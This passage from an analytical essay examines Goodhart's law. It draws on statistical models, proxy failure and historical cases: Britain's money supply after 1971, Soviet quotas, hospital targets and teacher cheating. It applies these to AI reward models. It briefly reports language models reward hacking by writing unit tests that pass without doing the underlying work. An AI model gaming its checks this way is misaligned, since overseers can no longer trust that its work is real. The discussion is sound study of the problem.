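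Their formula for this case sets the goal equal to the measure, M, plus one constant up to the boundary and plus another constant above it. Suppose the goal equals M up to 50 and M − 30 beyond that. Raising M from 50 to 51 then cuts the goal from 50 to 21, which is a reversal. But the goal then rises again, and once M passes 80 it is higher than it ever was below the boundary. More pressure keeps lowering the goal only if the relation slopes downwards in the new region.

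Even the relation between temperature and pressure in a steam boiler has the same weakness. An engineer who drew a straight line through the steam pressures at 100°C and 120°C would predict about 6 bar at 200°C, but the actual pressure is above 15 bar. Engineers can use temperature to control pressure because they know how the two are related across the whole curve.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that measures fail only when people respond to them, but it is not a theorem like the optimizer's curse. The buyer cannot tell from statistics alone whether yields keep rising beyond 4 bags. She would need to know something about fertilizer to predict a reversal, and if yields do keep rising, she loses nothing by taking the farm at the top of the list. The extremal argument gives her a reason to check, and to be less confident in a measure the further she applies it beyond the data behind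 it.

### Changing the causes

Noise and extrapolation can lead to a bad choice among things that already exist. Causal Goodhart arises when somebody intervenes instead. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three cases of causal Goodhart and illustrate two with school tests.

In the first case, the regulator intervenes on a shared cause of the measure and the goal. Two tests may be correlated partly because some pupils are generally good at taking tests. If a teacher trains that skill, the correlation will probably fall, because any remaining correlation has to come from other factors. Suppose each score is the sum of test-taking skill and an ability specific to that test, and all three vary equally and independently. The correlation is then 0.5. If the teacher drills the class until everyone is equally good at taking tests, it drops to zero, and the first test no longer predicts who will do well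 in the second. The pupils may still do better in both tests than before, and Manheim and Garrabrant are careful not to claim that the overall result is worse.

In the second case, someone intervenes on a link between the goal and the measure. Pupils' knowledge affects what they write, which determines their marks. A teacher who dictates the answers determines what pupils write, so their marks go up and no longer depend on what they know. In the third case, the teacher changes the marks directly.

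This can all happen without anyone making a mistake. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that even if a government understood wind perfectly, building many windmills in one area could slow the wind enough to invalidate its earlier figures. Steele's ban on wedding rings is another example.

In a footnote to the example of the altered marks, Manheim and Garrabrant count the act as causal Goodhart only if the teacher is the regulator, meaning the one who wants the pupils to learn and uses the marks to judge whether they have. If somebody else uses the marks to judge the teacher, the same act counts as adversarial Goodhart. The distinction therefore depends on what the people involved want, even though the marks become equally useless in both cases.

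Software tests are a recent example from AI. Careful programmers tend to write tests, so code with many tests is often good. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) classifies "add unit tests" as a case of causal Goodhart, because a language model can write tests that pass without doing the work that usually makes tests a sign of quality. The paper uses the other labels more loosely. It calls a case extremal whenever optimization beyond some threshold makes the result worse. The other mechanisms can also produce that outcome, so two AI papers that report "extremal Goodhart" may not have found the same thing.

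### What a second agent adds

In the adversarial model, the regulator's measure is again the goal plus an irrelevant term, X. A second agent, whose own goal is G_A, knows how the regulator will choose and narrows the options first, selecting for high values of G_A × X.

The restaurant example shows the effect of multiplying by X. Suppose a booking app decides which restaurants the visitor sees. X is the luck in each rating, and G_A is how far a restaurant's commission to the app is above average. The app keeps restaurants where G_A × X is high. Some of these pay a high commission and have lucky ratings, while others pay a low commission and have unlucky ones. The visitor then picks from the top of the ratings, which removes most of the unlucky restaurants, and she ends up in an overrated one that pays the app well. If luck averages zero across the city, an inspector who checked the full list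 of restaurants would find no correlation between the app's rule and commission.

Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the case closest to Campbell's law. They treat "cobra effects", in which the regulator's own reward prompts the manipulation, as a separate case. The app uses the regressional effect against the visitor by making sure she chooses among restaurants with a lot of luck in their ratings, without altering any rating or meal. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, an adversary can also push the regulator into an extreme region or intervene on causes. If they are right, strategic people cause the same statistical failures as careless choosers, but more deliberately. The people who respond in the economists' account would then be one source of these failures among several.

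### From selection to training

These effects come from searching for high scores, so they should apply directly to AI training, which searches for a system whose outputs score highly. Manheim and Garrabrant think the problem is especially serious in AI because it matters more as the amount of optimization grows, and AI can supply a great deal of optimization.

The argument is easiest to check without training. Suppose a developer has a language model write 100 answers to a question and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This is Smith and Winkler's example with 100 options instead of three. If the answers were all equally good and the reward model's errors were independent and normal, the highest score would overstate the answer's quality by about 2.5 standard deviations of the error.

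*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI systems that do research by making many attempts and returning the one with the best score. The more attempts such a system ranks, the more likely it is that the winner's score overstates its quality. Akhbari calls this an "overfitting tax" and points out that, in systems that generate new attempts from earlier successes, it applies to every attempt evaluated, so spreading a budget over more generations need not reduce it. In Akhbari's summary of the research on Goodhart's law, the gap between score and quality is a property of the proxy rather than of "the optimizer's intent".

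Training differs from picking the best of 100 answers because it changes the system that writes them. Each round makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, and eventually the system may write answers that it would almost never have written at the start. The reward model may have seen nothing like them, in which case the developer is in the same position as the buyer with the national list. Regressional effects then set only the minimum loss, and how much worse things get depends on how the reward model scores unfamiliar answers. That differs between reward models, and no general theorem about selection can determine it. Even the optimizer's curse describes an average over the errors an estimate might have had, whereas a developer trains against one reward model with its own particular errors.

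Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that general-purpose AI will always have a gap between what developers intend and what a system learns, because developers cannot fully express their intentions as a formula and finite training data cannot fully represent the world. They infer that a severe failure, in which further optimization works against the developers' goal, is "plausibly" the default under strong optimization, and they call for a limit on how far developers optimize such systems.

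Their first step is sound, because some discrepancy is practically certain. The second step requires more than the existence of a discrepancy. In the normal example, the discrepancy persists and grows with pressure, yet the goal improves at every level of pressure. Maier and colleagues know that some discrepancies are harmless, but they think these must meet narrow conditions that real ones are unlikely to satisfy. That claim is about the kind of errors AI systems have, and the certainty that there will be some error does not support it.

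### Regulators without motives

Manheim and Garrabrant do not claim to have derived what Goodhart and Campbell meant. They write in their first footnote that their categories "do not match what was originally discussed", because nobody had laid out the earlier terms formally. They also still use terms from public policy. A "regulator" with a goal chooses a metric, "agents" react, and a Goodhart effect concerns a goal that "the optimizer intends".

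The statistical models do not depend on human behaviour, though a critic could take this vocabulary as a sign that they do. In the regressional and extremal models, the regulator only discards whatever falls below a threshold, which a mechanical filter could do. Manheim and Garrabrant also mention evolution as a form of selection pressure, and evolution has no intentions. The only person the models require is someone whose goal is G, since without a goal there would be nothing to fall short of. In AI that person is the developer or the user, and neither she nor the system she trains needs to respond to anything.

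The footnote weakens this view more than the vocabulary does. If the categories don't match the original law, deriving them shows only that several related effects follow from statistics, not that Goodhart's law does. A developer can rely on those effects without mentioning Goodhart, and what happened to £M3 gives her no further reason to expect them.

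## The view that human and AI cases share one structure, and the doubt that they share more than a name

A developer who relies on statistics alone can ignore what happened to £M3, but she must also ignore what else economists and teachers have learned about bad measures. Some researchers think this discards too much. They regard a central bank, a brain, a population of peacocks and a training algorithm as examples of one kind of system, which tends to go wrong in the same way. If they are right, findings about schools are evidence about AI, and nobody has to show that an algorithm resembles a teacher in any other respect.

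### Proxy failure

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest statement of this position. It opens with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid for dead rats. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid one cent per tail instead. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, and some residents bred rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, people released these rats and the rat population surged.

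John and colleagues call this *proxy failure*. In every case, they argue, a *regulator* pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting *agents* according to a proxy, and this creates a pressure that pushes the proxy away from the goal. Agents need not be people, or even do anything, as long as they have more than one way of producing the proxy. These are four of the cases they list:

| Case | Regulator | Goal | Proxy | Agents |
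|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat bounty | Colonial government | Fewer rats | Tails delivered | Residents |
| Choice of mate | Peahens | Healthy offspring | Peacock's tail | Peacocks |
| Addiction | The brain's system for setting priorities | The person's wellbeing | Dopamine signals | Neural representations of possible actions |
| AI choosing a strategy | AI architecture | Success by ethical means | Objective function | Possible strategies |

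For the pressure to arise, the proxy must have consequences for the agents, and there must be many ways to raise it that are partly independent of the goal, such as breeding rats. John and colleagues suspect that more complex systems contain more of these shortcuts, which will be found sooner or later, either by agents or through random variation, but they say this idea "remains to be rigorously tested".

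Pressure does not always make a proxy fail, because some proxies are so closely tied to the goal that agents cannot fake them. A regulator may also be under pressure itself, since a firm that pays its staff for useless work can go bankrupt.

### Cases without schemers

The brain uses dopamine as a rough signal of how valuable an action is. Addictive drugs raise the signal directly, which strengthens the neural connections behind drug-taking, and drug-taking displaces other activities. The competing "agents" are patterns in the brain, which cannot plan to game anything.

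John and colleagues also compare peahens with universities. A peahen that preferred short tails would have short-tailed sons, whom other peahens would reject. When Princeton tried to stop grade inflation, no other university followed, students began to rank it lower, and it eventually gave up. The two cases share an explanation as well as a name. In both, a poor measure survives because whoever abandons it first loses out, whether or not anyone understands the situation.

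For AI, John and colleagues mostly cite other people's work, which they take to show that proxy failure does not require intentional gaming. Some of that work fits their definition badly. For example, when a diner picks from a fixed list of restaurants whose ratings have normally distributed errors, the ratings predict food quality just as well after she chooses as before, so nothing has pushed the proxy away from the goal. John and colleagues say in an appendix that such problems are of minor interest unless somebody acts on the result. Training fits the definition better, because each round produces new variants and the score affects which kinds become more common.

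### What the commentators disputed

In a commentary published with the article, the psychologist Bruce Burns argues that the trouble lies in conflicting goals. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This proxy can mislead, but it doesn't get worse with use, because memory has no goal that conflicts with good judgement. Burns suggests that the rat bounty might have worked reasonably well if the residents had wanted fewer rats as much as the officials did. If he is right, the remedy may be to align the goals instead of looking for a better proxy.

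Jonathan Bartlett objected that John and colleagues conflate two meanings of "selection". A person can choose an action to bring about a result years ahead, while natural selection can only favour or eliminate what already exists. John and colleagues had treated the two as equivalent because consequences determine what persists in both. A training algorithm resembles natural selection because it works from the scores of outputs the system has already produced, so a human example that depends on foresight may not apply to AI.

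John and colleagues admit a bigger weakness themselves. They say that existing models apply to particular fields, and that it is unclear what a formal model of the shared mechanism would look like. Yet in an interview published by the University of Bonn (2023), one of the team described "a fundamental information- or control-theoretical principle". Their article describes a pattern that recurs in many fields and gives a plausible account of why, but it does not establish such a principle, because nobody can yet use it to derive the behaviour of a new system.

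### Overfitting

Machine learning offers a case in which the supposed agents have no goals at all. Overfitting happens when a rule matches the data used to train it so closely that it predicts new cases worse. In a 2022 blog post, *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that this is the same phenomenon as teaching to the test. He calls such a reversal the "strong version" of Goodhart's law. (He describes his blog as a place for ideas too "weird, incomplete, or off-topic" for an academic paper.)

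Suppose a plant is 10 cm tall and grows exactly 1 cm a week. A gardener measures it at the start and after each of the next four weeks. Her readings are alternately 1 cm too high and 1 cm too low, so she writes down 11, 10, 13, 12 and 15. She wants a rule that gives the height halfway through each week, and she tries a flat line, the best-fitting straight line and a curve that passes through all five readings.

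| Rule | Average squared error on her readings | Average squared error halfway through each week |
|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 2.96 | 1.29 |
| Straight line | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Curve through every reading | 0 | 1.39 |

The curve fits perfectly but predicts worse than the flat line, which ignores growth altogether. Halfway through the first week, the curve gives the plant's height as less than 9 cm. This reversal counts against Burns, because the numbers that define a curve have no goals that could conflict with the gardener's.

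The comparison with a school is weaker in other respects. The gardener's measure and her goal are both prediction error, calculated on different data. If she had thousands of readings and their errors averaged out, even the flexible curve would come very close to the true line, but thousands of extra exam questions on the same topics would not make an exam cover what it leaves out. The gardener can also set aside a few readings and stop adding bends when the error on them starts to rise, whereas a ministry has no sample of "education itself" to set aside. Even in machine learning, a reversal is not certain, because very large neural networks can fit their training data perfectly and still predict well.

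Reward models can have both problems. Some of their errors come from too few human judgements, and collecting more will reduce these. But if the judges prefer confident answers to correct ones, more judgements will only make the reward model match that preference more closely. Overfitting is therefore only one way for a measure to fail, and a developer who treats every failure as overfitting will collect more data when she needs better judges.

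### When a comparison supports a conclusion

The opposite view is that "Goodhart's law" is one name for several unrelated problems. Manheim and Garrabrant count at least four mechanisms, so failures that look alike may need different remedies. A sceptic can add that reading about rat farms in Hanoi may make it easier to believe that an AI system will exploit its reward model, but the rat farms are evidence for that only if the same mechanism operates in both cases.

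Philosophers have worked out ways to test this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives Peter Achinstein's example of an analogy that supports no conclusion. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to think congruent line segments do. Likewise, filling in all four of John and colleagues' columns for an AI system does not show that the system will behave like the Hanoi case.

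Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that a good scientific analogy needs observable similarities, a causal link in the source case between those similarities and the feature to be carried over, and no known essential difference in the target case. The encyclopedia describes this as too strict, partly because it would rule out analogies in mathematics. Paul Bartha's later version requires a clear connection in the source case between the known similarities and the further feature, and reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target case. John Norton doubts that any general scheme can settle such questions. He thinks that a particular fact about the cases has to support each inference, as *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) explains.

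All three would ask what explains the failure in the human case, and whether that is also present in the AI case.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of bonuses passes this test. The teacher neglected her other teaching because it competed with exam preparation for her time and earned her no bonus. Suppose a developer trains a system to summarize medical studies in at most 100 words, with a score that counts the findings mentioned. Caveats compete with findings for space, and training favours summaries with more findings, so the caveats would probably disappear. The teacher wants money, while the system may want nothing, but that difference doesn't matter here. In the explanation, her wants only shift her hours towards whatever the bonus rewards, and training shifts words towards whatever the score counts in the same way.

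This mechanism also has a mathematical form that covers both cases. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In Neth's example, happiness x and beauty y compete for resources, so that

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20,

and neither can fall below zero. The goal is x + y, but the measure is x alone. Maximizing x pushes y down to 0 and x up to about 4.25. Somebody who started with 3 of each has gone from a total of 6 to 4.25, while somebody who started with 2 of each has gone from 4 to 4.25 and is slightly better off. In general, if every good thing uses up limited resources, maximizing the measure drives everything it omits to its lowest possible level. Whether the result is worse than the starting point depends on how low that level is. What carries over from the school to the AI system is therefore the neglect of whatever the measure omits, and any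 harm has to be shown separately.

Lucas's example of a temporary tax credit fails the test. Firms hurry to buy equipment before the credit ends because they expect it to end. Suppose a developer gives a bonus for short answers during the first tenth of training. By analogy, the system should produce a rush of very short answers while the bonus lasts. But nothing in an ordinary training algorithm depends on how the developer will score answers later, and a brief bonus should have less effect than a lasting one because it acts over fewer rounds. The analogy therefore gives the wrong answer even though John and colleagues' four parts are all present. It might give the right one for a system that knew the training schedule and acted on it, but this would have to be shown from the system's behaviour.

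### What the models take for granted

A mathematical model can still rely on an analogy when someone chooses what its symbols stand for. Writing M = G + discrepancy assumes that there is a single goal, G. This is natural for the height of a plant, but José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, another commentator on proxy failure, argues that goals such as justice or safety are too abstract for any one measure to capture. He thinks the rat bounty failed because it served an impossible goal, building a new France in Asia. Manheim lists confusion about the goal, or outright incoherence, among the main causes of bad metrics.

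Neth's model doesn't require one uniquely correct scale, so doubling every value of the goal changes nothing important, but the relative weights do matter. If one developer values happiness and beauty equally, moving from 3 of each to 4.25 of happiness and 0 of beauty is a reversal. If her colleague values happiness three times as much as beauty, the same move raises the total from 12 to about 12.7. They can agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether this is a case of Goodhart's law. In AI, a company, its users and the public may all want different things, so any claim of a reversal should specify whose goal is less well met.

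The same problem arises with brains. According to George Ainslie, the brain rewards addictive and healthy choices in the same way, and we can tell them apart only because the preference for the addictive ones is temporary. Calling wellbeing "the goal" of the dopamine system is therefore partly an observer's decision. John and colleagues say that words like "goal" and "hack" are often metaphors in such cases.

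The selection models also treat training as picking systems from a fixed distribution, but what a training run can reach next depends on what it has reached so far, and two runs may achieve the same score with systems that behave differently. The theorem that Neth discusses avoids this difficulty by assuming nothing about the route optimization takes. However, it describes only where optimization ends up, and Neth points out that it does not show how quickly optimization gets there. A developer who stops well short of the maximum therefore learns little from it about the system she has trained.

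### Whether the remedies carry over

Advice about schools and banks often includes using several measures at once. Heather Browning and Walter Veit describe how animal welfare researchers relied on signs of stress, such as hormone levels, and so overlooked whether animals had any positive experiences, until adding other measures helped. John and colleagues expect each new measure to lead to new ways around it, an arms race they call the "proxy treadmill", but Browning and Veit think a few well-chosen measures can end it.

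For AI, the benefit of combining measures depends on how independent their errors are. In the earlier example with a normal goal and equally large normal errors, the top 1% of options had an average goal value of 1.88. Averaging four measures with independent errors would raise this to 2.38. If the four always made the same error, it would stay at 1.88. Four reward models that learned from the same judges probably share many errors, so averaging them helps less than a developer might expect. In Neth's example, a second measure helps only if it tracks beauty.

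Secrecy carries over less well from people to AI. A teacher who doesn't know what the exam will cover has to teach the whole subject. Hiding the formula behind a reward model achieves nothing, because the training algorithm needs only the scores to find which answers do well. The nearest equivalent to a secret exam is a second measure that the developer never uses in training. It works like an unannounced school inspection, provided the developer doesn't use it to choose between versions of the system.

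Economists also recommend weaker incentives when people can easily distort a measure. In training, this would mean stopping earlier. In Neth's example, the person who started with 2 of each could raise x to 4 while leaving y at 2, which would use up all the resources and bring her total to 6. Raising x further reduces beauty (y), and the total falls to 4.25 when x reaches its maximum. She would do best to stop at x = 4, but she would have to observe y to know that. If the measure's only fault is normally distributed noise, stopping early just gives up part of the gain.

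## Whether the failures of central banks, planned economies and public services needed strategic behaviour

Advice to use several measures, or to weaken incentives, comes from experience with banks, factories and schools. Most of the stories that illustrate Goodhart's law also come from these institutions, and many are about cheating. Some of the best-known failures did involve a strategic response, but it is hard to find one in others, including the failure that Goodhart himself was watching.

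### Britain's money supply after 1971

In September 1971, Competition and Credit Control replaced Britain's direct limits on bank lending. It also ended a cartel in which the big high-street banks fixed the interest on ordinary deposit accounts at 2 percentage points below the Bank of England's official rate. The Bank of England's *Does the money supply really matter* describes a shift of attention at the same time from what banks lent to what they owed, which is mostly deposits and therefore money. The authorities in effect abandoned the policy in December 1973. Broad money had grown by 72% by then, according to Needham (2014).

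The Bank soon checked how accurate its money-demand equations had been. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, fitted them to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971, then compared their predictions with the outcomes in each of the next ten quarters. M3 here is the broad measure that preceded £M3 and also included foreign-currency deposits.

| Aggregate | Usual error in a quarter, 1963–71 | Quarters out of ten with an error more than twice as large, 1971–74 | Total growth, 1971–74 |
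|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (narrow) | 1.35% | 2 | about 20% |
| M3 (broad) | 0.95% | 8 | about 75% |

If an equation still holds, errors that large should occur in about one of every twenty quarters. The M3 equation's errors were that large in eight out of ten quarters, and each time M3 grew faster than predicted.

Hacche's main explanation is that the banks had started to compete. They bid for large deposits at market rates and issued certificates of deposit, which are large deposits that the holder can sell. The value of certificates held outside the banking system rose from about £420 million in September 1971 to £1,470 million at the end of 1972. M1 contains no deposits of this kind, which would explain why its equation did so much better.

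Companies could also profit by borrowing from banks and depositing the money at a higher rate. A bank charged its best customers 1 percentage point more than its base rate, and it was slow to change the base rate when market rates moved. Suppose the base rate was 9% and the market paid 11% on large deposits (figures invented for illustration). A company could borrow £1 million at 10%, deposit it at 11% and earn £10,000 a year. Bank lending and M3 would both rise by £1 million, although nobody had spent anything. In the old equation, higher market rates reduced the demand for money, but now they could make M3 grow.

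The company treasurers who did this were certainly calculating, but they gained from the gap between two interest rates, not from a high value of M3, and would have done the same if the Bank had never counted M3. They also had no published target to respond to. *The long road to 1981* stresses that a credit limit the government set in 1970 was not a target for the money supply, although some commentators took it for one. The government published no monetary targets until 1976, although the Treasury and the Bank had undisclosed ones from 1973, as Denis Healey, a later Chancellor, recalled in a passage quoted in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (Hotson, 2010). In November 1973 the Chancellor, Anthony Barber, described the objective as growth in money and credit compatible with sustainable growth and with the fight against inflation (Hansard, 1973), which was so general that a treasurer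 could hardly have gamed it.

The failure came from an intervention, because the new rules changed what people did with their money. It also has something in common with the case of the farmland buyer who drew a straight line through one valley. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, points out that the cartel had fixed the relation between interest rates for decades, so there was no experience of what would happen when it changed. The Bank could not have predicted the result from the data before 1971, however carefully it analysed them.

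Some people at the Bank saw the danger by thinking about how banks would behave rather than about equations. In 1969 three of its economists, including Goodhart, wrote internal papers on how to replace the lending limits. Goodhart recalls that the papers shared the view that if the limits and the cartel were abolished together, the authorities would need some power to stop banks from bidding for deposits. Otherwise competition could drive interest rates higher than politicians would tolerate. The new system went ahead without that power. *The long road to 1981* adds that interest rates were supposed to become more flexible, but raising them became politically unacceptable.

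Canada ended a similar cartel in 1967, and Hacche notes that its monetary aggregates behaved over the next two years much as Britain's did after 1971. This rough parallel fits the view that freeing the banks did the damage. But that explanation is incomplete, because when Hacche added the interest rate on certificates of deposit to the equation, only part of the error disappeared.

### Whether the best record explains the worst failure

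Regression to the mean might still explain some of the disappointment in other countries, if they chose their aggregates for an outstanding record, as *Goodhart's law* describes. This is an inference from Goodhart's remark, and nobody seems to have tested it across countries. A proper test would compare all of each country's aggregates, including those the central bank did not choose, before and after the choice.

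Hacche's figures allow a crude check for Britain. Before 1971 the M3 equation had the smaller usual error, so an official who wanted the more predictable aggregate would have picked M3. Suppose this advantage was luck and the true error of both equations was 1.35%. The M3 equation would then have missed by more than 1.9%, twice its earlier error, in only one or two quarters out of ten, and the misses would have fallen in both directions. Eight misses in the same direction must have had another cause. Selection could explain why M3 became as unreliable as M1, but not why it became so much worse.

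Hotson, who worked at the Bank for most of the period, reports that by 1976, when Britain chose its published target, officials knew they had no usable equation for M3 or £M3. An internal note from 1977 said there was "no obvious simple, single equation" for the demand for M3. M1 had the better record by then, and the Bank proposed a target for it alongside £M3. A Treasury official objected that this would give the Bank more say over interest rates.

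What had appealed to the Bank, the link between £M3 and its sources of credit, is an accounting identity. Leaving out some smaller items,

growth in £M3 = government borrowing − government debt sold to the public outside the banks + bank lending + net money from abroad.

Limiting £M3 therefore also limited government borrowing, unless the government could sell more debt or hold down bank lending. Hotson calls the arrangement "a conceit intended to shackle the state's spending bureaucracies". Wood, in *The Monetary Policy Decision Process in the United Kingdom*, notes that the official reasons given in 1980 for preferring £M3 did not include a closer relation to future inflation.

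The breakdowns Goodhart noticed are also hard to explain as a public response to targets, because they happened between 1972 and 1974 and no country published a target until West Germany did in late 1974. The United States, Switzerland and Canada followed in 1975. Central banks may well have had favourite aggregates before they published targets, but few outsiders could have changed their behaviour because of it. What Goodhart noticed may instead reflect which aggregates were most exposed to changes in banking. In the United States, M1 was the aggregate whose relation with spending changed sharply after 1980, around the time banks nationwide began paying interest on current accounts.

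### Banks that knew the rule

Banks did respond strategically when the authorities regulated a number directly. Under the old lending limits, bank customers often had overdrafts that they had arranged but not yet used, and the Treasury wanted figures on these. Goodhart says the heads of the banks resisted because they suspected that once the figures existed, the authorities would try to control them, and he thinks this suspicion was right.

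The banks' customers also looked ahead. When they expected tighter lending limits, they drew on their overdrafts before the banks could withdraw them, which increased lending.

The 1971 rules required each bank to hold certain safe, easily sold assets worth at least an eighth of its main deposits, so that the authorities could restrain lending by restricting the supply of these assets. But loans to discount houses, firms that dealt in short-term debt, counted towards the ratio. Wood explains that a bank could create such a loan at will by getting a discount house to hold more of its bills. The Bank then required the discount houses to keep half of their assets in public sector debt. This raised demand for Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt, and pulled their interest rate out of line with the rest of the market. The Bank's own lending rate followed the Treasury bill rate,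 so the attempt to repair the ratio distorted the lending rate too.

At the end of 1973 the authorities then introduced the "corset", which Goodhart helped to design, to penalise banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks knew the limit and lost money if they exceeded it, so they had a reason to find a way around it. Instead of lending to a company, a bank could guarantee the company's short-term bills, which other investors then bought. The company got its money, but no deposit appeared in £M3. The authorities abolished the corset in June 1980 and business returned to the banks. In the year to early 1981, according to figures quoted by Wood, £M3 grew by 18.5% and M1 by only 5.8%. The end of the corset was not the only cause of the jump in £M3, but it makes the jump a poor guide to how much easier credit had become.

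The authorities responded to their own targets too. Wood observes that they always deliberately announced a new target before the old one expired, so that there was never a final month in which everyone could see exactly what they had to do. Hotson remembers two senior colleagues agonising over how to draw the chart of money growth against its target "without stretching readers' credulity too much".

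### Soviet quotas

Soviet planners set output quotas for factories and paid managers bonuses for meeting them. The planners often had to express quotas in tonnes, metres or numbers of items, because nobody could list every product a factory ought to make. A steelworks with a quota in tonnes did best by rolling thick, heavy sheet, even if its customers wanted thin sheet.

The most famous example, a nail factory that fills its quota with one gigantic nail, comes from a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil* that the economist Alec Nove helped make known in the West. The problem it mocked was real, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave better evidence of it in 1959, when he complained publicly that factories were making chandeliers as heavy as possible because planners counted output in tonnes. Joseph Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) drew on interviews with emigrants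 who had worked in Soviet industry and who described managers hiding capacity, hoarding materials and letting quality slip to meet the plan. The emigrants were not a representative sample, and their accounts cannot establish how much output was wasted, but Soviet newspapers made much the same complaints.

Planned economies could have ended up with heavy sheet steel without managers gaming their targets. If planners had expanded whichever steelworks produced the most tonnes, the ones that happened to make thick sheet would have grown at the expense of the others.

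The "ratchet effect" is different. Planners tended to raise a factory's quota after a good year, so a manager who beat the quota easily made the next one harder. Martin Weitzman modelled this in 1980. Suppose a manager earns one rouble for each tonne above the quota, and planners move the quota each year 30% of the way from its old level to the latest output. An extra tonne earns a rouble today but raises next year's quota by 0.3 tonnes, the following year's by 0.21, and so on. If the manager discounts future income at 10% a year, the lost bonuses are worth 0.75 roubles, so the manager holds back because the real reward is only 0.25.

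The ratchet effect, in which managers hold back output so that planners won't raise their next target, depends on foresight. A process that merely kept the factories with the highest output would never favour one that produced less than it could. The ratchet is therefore among the institutional failures hardest to explain without someone who understands how current output will affect later targets.

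### Hospitals and schools

In the early 2000s the English health service published ratings of its hospitals and ambulance services, based heavily on waiting times. Managers of badly rated organisations could lose their jobs, and critics called the regime "targets and terror". Ambulances were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that some services had recorded suspiciously many arrivals just inside that limit and very few just outside it. They also reported that some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances because the four-hour limit for emergency departments began only when the patient came through the door.

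In a more serious case, an eye hospital in Bristol met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Bevan and Hood report that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and that the true figure was probably higher. The multitask model predicts this shift towards work that has a target. Nobody had to falsify a number, because each appointment for a new patient took time that a returning patient might have had.

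Yet long waits did become rarer. Carol Propper and her co-authors found in 2008 that they fell in England relative to Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not adopt the same regime. In a 2010 study, they found no clear sign of damage to other aspects of hospital care. That result is compatible with the harm to the eye patients, because national averages can hide harm to a small group. But someone who knew only the stories of gaming would probably have misjudged the overall effect.

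The best evidence on how common cheating is comes from Chicago, where Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt studied test results from the 1990s. They looked for classes that had both a large rise in scores that disappeared the next year, under a different teacher, and an unlikely pattern of answers, such as a block of identical answers to hard questions from pupils who had got easier ones wrong. In their 2003 article, they estimated that serious cheating by teachers or other staff occurred in at least 4 to 5% of elementary school classrooms each year, and that it became more common when more depended on the results. When Chicago later retested some of the classes under closer supervision, scores fell sharply in those the method had flagged but not in the others.

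Changing a pupil's answers is strategic behaviour by any definition. The great majority of classrooms showed no sign of it, although the method was not designed to detect teachers who stayed within the rules and drilled their pupils for the test.

### Citations, rats and cobras

A measure that becomes a target may later decay for some other reason. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of her papers have at least 20 citations each. Universities use the number in hiring and promotion. Vladlen Koltun and David Hafner reported in 2021 that its correlation with scientific awards had fallen substantially. They connect this decline, which looks like a textbook case of Goodhart's law, with changes in authorship. When hundreds of people sign one paper, each of them gets full credit for its citations. Some scientists may add their names to papers to raise their h-index. Others belong to large teams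 because an experiment in particle physics needs hundreds of people, and they would do so even if the h-index didn't exist. Koltun and Hafner found that dividing each paper's citations among its authors restored much of the correlation, whatever the reason for the long lists of names.

The Hanoi rat bounty is better documented than most colourful stories. The historian Michael Vann reconstructed it from French colonial records. The city first paid teams of rat catchers to work in the sewers, and later offered the public a bounty on rat tails. Officials then found tailless rats and discovered that people were breeding rats. The records are good evidence that people exploited the scheme, but they cannot show how many of the tails came from rats bred for the bounty.

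The cobra story is almost the same, except that British officials in Delhi pay for dead snakes and residents breed cobras. The German economist Horst Siebert made it famous with his 2001 book *Der Kobra-Effekt*. Nobody seems to have produced a record of it from the time, but writers on perverse incentives, including Manheim and Garrabrant, have adopted "cobra effect" as a technical term. Hanoi shows that the mechanism can occur, but the cobra story should not count as a second case.

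### How often targets fail

People remember these cases because something went wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often targets fail. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 targets fail badly, and that writers describe 40 of those failures and 10 of the other 950 targets. In the literature, 80% of targets would then have failed badly, when the true rate was 5%. The real figures are unknown because nobody has a list of all the targets that governments and companies have ever set.

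The Bank of England's statisticians predicted demand for banknotes from consumer spending, and the Bank used the forecasts to decide how many notes to print. Hotson describes their equation as the most robust money-demand equation the Bank had. It kept working through years of use, probably because printing enough notes to meet demand gives nobody a reason to want more or fewer of them.

Successful targets can also be hard to interpret. Germany's central bank kept a monetary target until the end of 1998. It missed the target about half the time, yet German inflation was usually well below Britain's. Some economists conclude that the bank based its decisions on inflation and treated the money target as a guide. A target that officials are willing to miss puts less pressure on the measure, which may be part of why the target lasted.

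*The Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (Hartmann, Huang and Schoenmaker, 2018) quotes a version of Goodhart's law without the hedge, in which a regularity that a government relies on for control "will collapse". The record doesn't support so strong a claim. It shows that a measure can fail badly within two or three years of a change in policy, as M3 did, and that a target can improve what it measures while seriously harming people it leaves out, as in the English hospitals.

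A teacher altering answer sheets is more memorable than a change in the interest paid on large deposits, so famous failures will involve cheating more often than a random sample of failures would. The amount of cheating among them is therefore weak evidence that measures fail only when people cheat. The case that gave the law its name is evidence against that claim, since M3 stopped tracking incomes when hardly anyone outside the authorities had a reason to care about its level.

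## Whether the statistical effects are strong enough to make a target harmful

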